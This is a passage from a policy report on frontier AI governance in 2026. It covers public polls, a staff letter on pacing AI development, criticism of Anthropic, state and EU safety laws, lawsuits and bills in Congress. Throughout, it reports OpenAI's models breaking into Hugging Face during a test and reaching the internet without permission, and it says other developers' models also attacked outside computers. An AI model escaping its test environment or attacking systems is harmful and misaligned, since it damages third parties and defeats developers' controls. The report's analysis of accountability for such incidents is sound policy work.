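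INPO's form of inspection would be hard to copy for AI. Utilities lend engineers to inspect each other's plants, but Anthropic is unlikely to let OpenAI's engineers study how it trains models, and both companies would worry about competition law. AI inspectors would have to come from government or independent groups such as METR, which would need many more skilled staff.

The accord has no penalties, and as in the game with two companies, detection alone doesn't deter cheating. Insurers could penalize developers by charging them more after a bad audit, but the accord doesn't require auditors to give a grade that insurers could use.

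The US government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, so frontier developers do face a legal threat. But the government's order contained no details, so other developers could learn little about what to fix. A nuclear operator, by contrast, knows which rules the NRC enforces and can repair a fault before the regulator acts. Of the five conditions, frontier developers clearly meet only the first.

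### Limits of the comparison

AI changes much faster than nuclear plants do. At the pace Anthropic kept between April and November 2026, it would release about ten versions of its most capable model line during one of INPO's two-year inspection cycles. INPO also needed time to gain authority, since some members challenged it during its first five years. AI inspectors would have to continuously examine a company's methods and monitoring, as well as individual models.

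Nobody has agreed what to measure in frontier AI. In nuclear power, INPO can track workers' exposure to radiation. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme only because US law made plants report their toxic emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Frontier AI is one of those industries, at least until all developers have to count security failures and dangerous behaviour by the same rules.

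Foreign competition is a further difficulty. A badly run reactor abroad can damage the nuclear industry's reputation, but it doesn't take customers from an American plant. Chinese AI developers compete with American ones, and people can download some Chinese models without dealing with any company that an American body could inspect. Strict membership rules might therefore push some customers to less careful developers.

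Heavy compliance requirements can also harm small companies. Mitch and colleagues found that many small businesses, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, saw the security rules for defence work as a serious barrier, and some gave up on such work. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026) reports a related complaint from executives at small brokers, who believe FINRA targets them because they can't afford to fight back. Cost is a weak excuse for companies as rich as OpenAI or Google to avoid security rules, but it could keep a new developer from competing with them. Several existing systems reduce this problem by setting stricter rules only where a breach would do more damage.

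Detailed rules can also lead organisations to focus on paperwork. A security expert told RAND that some treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume they are secure once they have finished the list. Rules that specify the result let organisations choose how to achieve it. A university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building, for example, would do better to control who enters it than to fence the campus. But skilled inspectors then have to judge whether each company's plan is good enough, and agencies have often had too few of them. The number of US health department staff investigating breaches of patients' data fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while the number of cases rose sharply.

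## What AI company staff, experts and the public say

Pollsters have asked Americans how much risk they will accept from AI and whom they trust to limit it. Employees of AI companies and outside experts have also signed public statements. These are harder to interpret than polls, but the signers often know more about the subject than the people polled.

### What Americans tell pollsters

The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September, and 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that another 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow.

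The margin of error is 2.9 percentage points, so the overall majority is secure. Among Democrats, 76% said AI was moving too fast, as did 54% of Republicans, but these figures are less certain because the margin for a single party is wider. If Republicans made up a third of the sample, their margin would be about 5 points, and the true Republican share could be slightly below half.

Two other polls from the same autumn used different questions. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered regulation, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* covered slowing or stopping AI.

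| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Keeping AI under human control, as a government priority | About 80% extremely or very important |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Which party would handle AI better | 23% Democrats, 21% Republicans, 39% neither |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Amount of regulation | 66% more, 12% less |
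| CBS News, September 2026 | Slowing or stopping development | Americans want to slow it but not stop it |

Small differences in poll questions matter a great deal. The 64% who told AP-NORC that AI is moving too fast can include both people who want companies to test each model for another month and people who want a permanent ban. Campaigners for either policy can quote that figure, but the CBS result suggests that a ban would be much less popular than a slowdown.

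The AP-NORC poll also let people rate several priorities as important without choosing between them. About 80% rated human control highly, and slightly under half rated competing with China highly. If the second figure was 45%, at least 25% of adults must have rated both highly (80 + 45 − 100). Those people would have to choose if asked, for example, whether to slow down even if China catches up.

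"More regulation" is vaguer still, and the 66% can't be read as support for any particular rule, such as compulsory testing before release or stronger protection of model weights. People want regulation for different reasons. A truck driver in Minnesota, for example, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Support for more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026, and Navigator Research found majorities for it in both parties and even among the heaviest users of AI.

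Navigator's respondents preferred independent experts to both the government and the AI industry as regulators. This supports having outside auditors check companies rather than letting companies check themselves. But auditors need legal powers to demand evidence and act on what they find. Those powers would have to come from politicians, whom the public doesn't trust much on AI either.

Navigator found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but still rank it below inflation and the economy. A member of Congress who opposes AI rules may lose few votes if most people who want the rules vote based on prices. Data centres are a partial exception, since they became a prominent issue in several major races before the November midterm elections.

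All three polls surveyed only Americans, so they can't show whether people in China or Europe would support a joint slowdown. Polls also can't show whether a policy would work. Most Americans might have welcomed the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in 1990, but testing whether it worked required emissions records.

### What the staff letter asks for

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Its one request is that the US government support international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers feared that once AI automates AI research, capabilities could grow too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They also thought competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

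The letter's signers do not ask anyone to slow down now. They also don't say what would justify a slowdown, who would order one, or what would happen to a company that refused. Their employers didn't promise anything, whereas the pacing framework that state lawmakers proposed in September would require the companies themselves to negotiate limits. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that experts said the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold them all to the same rules at the same time.

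On its first day, 1,134 AI insiders signed a letter asking Washington for a way to slow AI (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The total reached 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison wrote about the letter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

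Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. OpenAI did so cautiously, saying that AI development might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped to shape the wording. The letter was therefore partly a statement of company policy, and much less of a staff rebellion than the number of signatures might suggest.

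The signers had differing views, according to comments quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

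Jacob Coxon, then an Anthropic researcher, signed the same letter as Amodei. He resigned in September, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives", and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters in November.

### Why signatures are not a sample

AP-NORC draws its respondents from a panel recruited by random selection, so about 2,000 answers can represent the country to within a few percentage points. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were self-selected, so nobody can use their signatures to calculate a margin of error for the views of AI company staff.

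Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count by Andrew Trask that compares early signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

The other 96% may disagree with the letter, or they may have missed it, dislike open letters or worry about their careers. Support among staff could therefore be anywhere from a few per cent to a large majority.

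The differences between companies are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's employees signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's, perhaps because they are more worried or because their chief executive had signed. The staff numbers are rough, and the Google signers include at least one person from its cloud business rather than DeepMind.

akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a GitHub user's copy of the first day's list, has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Nearly a quarter withheld their names from a letter that two of the largest employers had endorsed. The named signers include a recruiter and an account executive as well as many researchers, so a signature isn't always an expert opinion.

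The letter shows that some of the people who know these models best think a slowdown may become necessary. But a few specific warnings, like the e-mails two OpenAI employees sent before the Hugging Face attack, can be better evidence than a thousand signatures on a general statement.

The wording of a letter also affects who will sign it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for far less, and people who run the companies' research signed it. Mowshowitz thinks some of them would not have signed a more explicit letter.

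Nate Soares thought the letter was too mild. He leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. He said some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and others at more than 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed that much about a bridge's safety, it would be closed immediately.

### The statement against Anthropic

More Anthropic employees signed the July letter than employees of any other company, but in November Anthropic was itself the target of a statement. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and published it on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

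The signatories make three main charges:

- **Anthropic is racing to build what it warns about.** It says that self-improving AI could escape human control, but it is trying to build such AI first. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, the Center for AI Safety adds that Anthropic promotes this work to investors as a core advantage. Anthropic had told investors on 10 November that it had met its own threshold for automated research, so it can hardly deny how far this work has gone.
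- **It weakened its safety pledges.** This is true of the duty to pause, which Anthropic dropped in February. The statement's word "quietly" is unfair, however, because Anthropic announced the change and explained its reasons at length.
- **It lobbied for its own benefit.** The statement refers to "self-serving regulation", while the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The first phrase can appeal to people who think Anthropic wants too much regulation as well as to those who think it wants too little.

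That breadth helps explain why the signatories include both Soares and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its image and still want opposite policies, so the statement isn't evidence of support for any particular rule.

Many signatories are eminent in other fields, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker and three mathematicians who have won the Fields Medal. They can judge whether Anthropic's public statements are consistent, but most have no special knowledge of its safeguards. A few signatories have commercial interests, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

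The statement's introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and explains that the signatories singled out Anthropic because it presents itself as an AI safety company. The statement does not rank Anthropic below its rivals on safety. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project both signed, although their organisations had each given Anthropic the highest grade of any company they assessed. Signing is consistent with those grades if even the best developer isn't safe enough.

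Steven Adler, whose non-profit Guidelight helped to organise "Pacing the Frontier", said that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). This is one critic's impression, and nobody has polled the researchers.

Anthropic has defended itself in general terms. In an article published ten days after the statement, a spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to show "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially" and remained true to its vision. After Coxon's resignation in September, Anthropic had claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its testing and its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The policy is a weak answer to the charge of broken pledges,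 because Anthropic removed the duty to pause from it.

Investors weren't visibly deterred by a statement published one day before Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. The statement had little time to change anyone's mind, so the offering is a poor test of whether a damaged reputation costs an AI company money. But it gives other developers little reason to fear that weakening a promise will deter investors.

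### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Some sceptics think AI companies talk about danger because it helps them. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as the newsletter Briefs reported. Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit a company or industry, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. Amodei replied that Anthropic believed in "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" (Amodei, 2025, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*).

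Whether a rule protects large companies depends on its design. A costly licence for every developer would keep newcomers out, while a speed limit on only the most advanced models would mainly restrict the companies whose staff signed "Pacing the Frontier". The letter proposes neither, so critics can't yet show that it would favour the signers' employers, and even if it did, its warning could still be true.

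The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky had a simpler objection to the letter: "It is their company. They could just stop." Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that they had halted some training, which partly supports his point, though the halts were brief. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The signers acknowledged this problem by asking for an international effort, but their request does not solve it.

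Other sceptics think the danger itself is exaggerated. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival developers' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web. The letter does rest partly on the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. Those companies have an interest in that forecast, because it can alarm the public but also attract investors, who may pay more for a company that expects to get there first.

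The break-in at Hugging Face is stronger evidence than a forecast because it happened. It showed that a developer could lose control of its models during a test, but not that AI will soon improve itself faster than people can follow. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research inside the companies would help settle whether it will, but Anthropic has kept much of that evidence out of METR's public reports.

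## What binding rules require, and the case for and against more

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but frontier developers already have to obey some laws. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, duties for developers of the most capable models began in August 2025.

### What the laws require

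California's *SB 53* (2025) covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, but its main duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework on ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessments, internal use and the protection of unreleased weights.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Lawmakers then brought it closer to the California law. The final version also lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write further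 rules.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Its law goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models adequately. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes in detail how to do this. The Code is voluntary, but developers that decline to sign it, as Meta did, must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

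The table uses the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as passed by the Illinois Senate, the EU Act as adopted in 2024, and the 2025 Code.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers using over 10²⁶ calculations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
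| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same, but the framework must go into detail | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Under the Code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to limit risk |
| Security of weights | Describe their practices and follow them; no minimum level | Same | Same | Act: adequate protection. Code: state which attackers the defences should stop, and meet that goal |
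| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who manage severe risks; requires an anonymous internal channel | Nothing in this law | Same as California | General EU protections apply |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
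| Power to block a release | None | None on safety grounds | None on safety grounds | No approval in advance, but the European Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model |

Most of the American duties concern disclosure. None of the three state laws sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be or a minimum standard for guarding its weights. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate until they file a disclosure statement, but the statement lists owners, addresses and contact people, and officials don't use it to judge whether a model is safe. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

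Even so, the disclosure duties make some voluntary practices mandatory. California now requires the developer of a frontier model to publish its report by the day of release, not weeks later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, but at least some officials now receive regular information about models that the public can't see.

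All three states define reportable incidents narrowly. A company has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy agency copied a company's best model, these laws would not require the company to tell anyone until somebody was hurt. The EU Code, by contrast, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious security breaches, including the theft of weights.

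OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. Under California's wording, the break-in would therefore probably be reportable only if the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, did so outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and thereby showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The fines are also small. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of that, while the European maximum would be $600 million. A few weeks' lead over a rival could easily be worth more than $1 million. A state could seek penalties for several violations at once, and a public finding that a company broke the law would harm its reputation, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major model.

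### Has the law changed what companies do?

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, nearly five months after California's law came into force. It serves as the company's framework under that law and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU Code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) still called the older Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach.

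Some promises in OpenAI's new framework now have legal force. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and California could seek a penalty if it did. But OpenAI decides which level is acceptable, so the state would have to show that the company had ignored its own judgement. Other promises are easier to check, such as publishing important changes to the framework within 30 days and deciding every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

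OpenAI's framework mostly describes practices the company already had, so it is weak evidence that California's SB 53 made the company safer. The legislature acknowledged in the law that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. So far, the law has mainly made it riskier for developers to ignore their frameworks.

The Hugging Face incident shows the limits of that effect. OpenAI's framework describes models running in isolated environments with outbound connections restricted "by default". At about the time OpenAI published this, a model reached the internet without permission, and staff failed to pass on the warning even though California's law had been in force for months. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its own framework, because "by default" allows for exceptions and the framework covers internal models only "in some cases".

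Outsiders can't yet use incident reports to judge the law. The reports are exempt from California's public records act, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. It will combine all companies' incidents, so readers may learn the total but not which developer had the most.

In an early test of enforcement, the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

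It was more open about Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). A subpoena can compel a company to hand over documents, which no outside scorer or journalist can do.

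### The lawsuits

The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September, in the first major lawsuit over the incident. It argued that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

The case relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids people to knowingly access a system without permission or cause someone else to do so. Another California law, in force since January, bars defendants who developed or used an AI system from escaping responsibility by showing that it caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI therefore can't defend itself by arguing that its models acted on their own, but the non-profit still has to prove its case, including that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

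The group wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Such an order could restrict OpenAI's conduct much more directly than SB 53 does. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

In mid-November, California sued as well. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also calls the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is an old legal claim against conduct that harms the public, and it doesn't depend on any law about AI.

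Stanciuc (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI". OpenAI's objection has some merit, since models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also attacked outside computers during tests, but the Hugging Face break-in was unusually serious. The larger worry is that the suit gives other developers another reason to disclose less, unless a law requires them to report.

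A third case goes much further, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings about the danger. A judge may hesitate to stop an industry under a general business law, especially when legislators have chosen to regulate it mainly through disclosure.

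All these claims are still allegations. A ruling that developers are liable for what their models do in tests could give them a stronger reason to monitor those tests than a $1 million fine does. But a court can take years to decide, and by then the companies will have replaced those models many times.

### Bills in Congress and a plan for an international compact

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in other ways:

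- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could still block a dangerous model, but companies would have less guidance in advance on what counts as safe enough.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The company couldn't launch simply because officials were slow to object.
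- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act deals most directly with the failures of 2026. Had it been in force, evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed in June that tests were continuing despite a security alert, and Hugging Face would have had a clearer claim for damages. A limit on capability growth would also address training and internal use, which approval before release largely doesn't cover. However, most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

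The leading companies want very different things from Congress. The table is based on *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares the companies' main policy statements. Microsoft's statement dates from 2023.

| Company | Government control over releases | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency that could block a model with a significant risk of catastrophe | Yes, with measures such as assigning assessors at random |
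| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing centre; no stated view on whether it should be able to halt releases | Yes, in every state law |
| Google | Developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Yes, yearly, at first on whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft | A licence to deploy the most capable models | Outside testing as part of licensing |
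| Meta | No review before release; companies would share partly trained models and staff with the government | Not mentioned |

Meta's proposal is closer to regulation than it first appears. Officials who see a model during training could learn about a danger earlier than officials who see it a month before launch, but they would have no power to act on what they learned.

Any American law would do little to constrain foreign developers. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The UK Prime Minister's Office set out the plan on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. China, the country that American opponents of regulation worry about most, belongs to the G20 and so could join the compact. But the compact is only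 a plan so far, and without inspections or penalties it would have the same weakness as the White House accord.

### Arguments for more binding rules

**Competition.** A law could slow every developer at once, which would answer Anthropic's argument that no company can slow down for long alone.

Under existing American laws, a company can publish its framework, report its incidents and still train as fast as it likes. The argument therefore supports rules that limit speed or require safeguards before release, such as those in the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, but gives little support to another state disclosure law.

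Verification is weak. California's legislature found that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. The law firm Cooley sees the Illinois audits as part of a shift from disclosure to verification (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly also settled several points that the White House accord leaves open. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have people with technical expertise in frontier safety and must see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The audit report must describe any important departures from the law's requirements, and the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

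Critics can reply that an audit required by law may still be poor. The developer chooses the auditor, who can favour that client in the hope of being hired again. Outside certification also had no discernible effect on the chemical industry's emissions or accidents. Assigning auditors at random, as Anthropic proposes, would deal with the conflict of interest. Making audits effective is harder, because auditors would need to test whether safeguards work, while the Illinois law mainly requires them to check whether the company follows its framework and has suitable internal controls.

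**Costs to outsiders.** Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". Hugging Face bore part of the cost of a test it had not agreed to and could not profit from.

Suppose a developer's test has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $10 million, so it is worth spending up to that amount to remove the risk. If the developer expects to pay only a $1 million fine if the damage occurs, its own expected cost is $10,000. A company that cared only about profit would spend no more than that on prevention, a thousandth of what removing the risk is worth to the public.

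Opponents of new rules can answer that lawsuits already make companies pay for the harm they cause. Lawsuits work reasonably well for a break-in with a known victim and cause, but badly for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns and money can't compensate people who are killed. Victims may also be unable to prove which model helped an attacker. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would help with smaller harms, but preventing the largest ones requires rules that apply before harm occurs.

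### Arguments against

**The technology changes too fast.** All three state laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, which measures the computing used in training, not how dangerous the resulting model is. A company that uses more efficient methods, or copies a stronger model through distillation, might build a dangerous model while staying below the threshold. Even the laws' sponsors expect AI to advance faster than governments can respond.

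Legislators can partly solve this by letting an agency update the details. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, though the legislature would still have to adopt them. New York's new office can add reporting duties without another vote. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law, told the Daily Herald that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel by "building safeguards", not by banning them or leaving them alone. His comparison is a fair answer to people who think regulation always kills a technology, but cars, electricity and air travel took decades to spread, while frontier developers replace their best models every few months.

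**States lack expertise.** California's incident reports go to an emergency services office, Illinois's to an emergency management agency and the attorney general, and New York's to a financial regulator. None of these bodies was set up to judge AI models. OpenAI wants states to lead on subjects such as child safety and energy, and the federal government to handle national security and highly technical reviews.

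New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, so money needn't be the main obstacle. Hiring is harder, since an engineer who can evaluate a frontier model can earn far more by building one. But checking whether a company published a report on time takes much less expertise than deciding whether a model is safe to release, so the objection is more serious for the bills in Congress than for the state laws. A federal agency would also need protection from political pressure, which is already a concern at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre.

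**Rules protect the largest companies.** David Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour, and some competitors of the leading companies have also opposed those companies' calls for rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, which suggests at least that they didn't expect it to hurt them much.

The present laws do little to protect incumbents. Developers with revenue of $500 million or less don't have to publish a framework, and California's penalties apply only to large developers. California's legislature accepted this limit while acknowledging that smaller companies' models might also pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law. Requiring a licence for every advanced model could protect incumbents much more, but Congress could reduce the cost to start-ups by paying for the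 tests or by requiring licences only for the most dangerous models.

One argument against more binding rules is that rivals abroad will not wait. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. President Trump, who has a similar concern, said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

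This is a serious argument against long approval periods, but not against most rules now in force. A company can publish its California report on launch day, so the report needn't delay the launch. Security rules might even protect an American lead, because a rival that steals a model's weights catches up without doing the research. A speed limit would shrink that lead if Chinese developers ignored it. Anthropic proposes to address this by seeking an agreement with China to slow self-improving AI, modelled on the Cold War treaties that limited nuclear weapons. Those treaties took years to negotiate, and inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can measure AI research.

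The Trump administration also objects to different rules in different states. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has criticised the current patchwork of state rules too.

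The three laws are much alike, however. They set the same computing and revenue thresholds and require frameworks to cover nearly the same subjects. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that they have in effect created a national standard. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives more weight to differences such as New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but a company that reports every incident to all three states within 72 hours would also meet California's 15-day deadline. Each state can also let developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following equivalent federal ones. The complaint about a patchwork will become stronger if other states pass laws that conflict with these.

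### Making companies keep their own promises

A middle position is that the law should let companies write their own safety rules and punish them for breaking them. California already does this, and the Illinois audits will check whether companies comply with their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. Google similarly proposes audits that first examine whether a company followed its own process.

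This approach avoids several objections to regulation. Companies can update a technical rule in days, officials don't have to invent standards for systems they know little about, and a small developer can write a policy that fits its business. It also makes safety promises more informative, because a company will think harder before publishing a promise it expects someone to enforce.

But requiring companies to follow their own frameworks rewards them for promising less. Suppose one developer promises to halt training when a model reaches a dangerous threshold, and another promises only to "consider" halting. Both reach the threshold and continue training. Only the first has broken its framework, although both have created the same danger, and a lawyer at either company would advise using the weaker wording next time. California allows such a change as long as the company publishes the new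 text and a justification within 30 days.

When Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, he told Fortune that the law in effect requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. He thought this low bar made a violation especially embarrassing.

Lawmakers could keep the benefits of this approach and still set a minimum. They could require every large developer to report stolen weights within days, monitor any test in which a model might attack real systems, and state in advance what would make it stop. They could also bar developers from weakening a framework until an outside reviewer had commented on the change. Companies could still promise more, but they could not avoid these duties by leaving them out of their frameworks.
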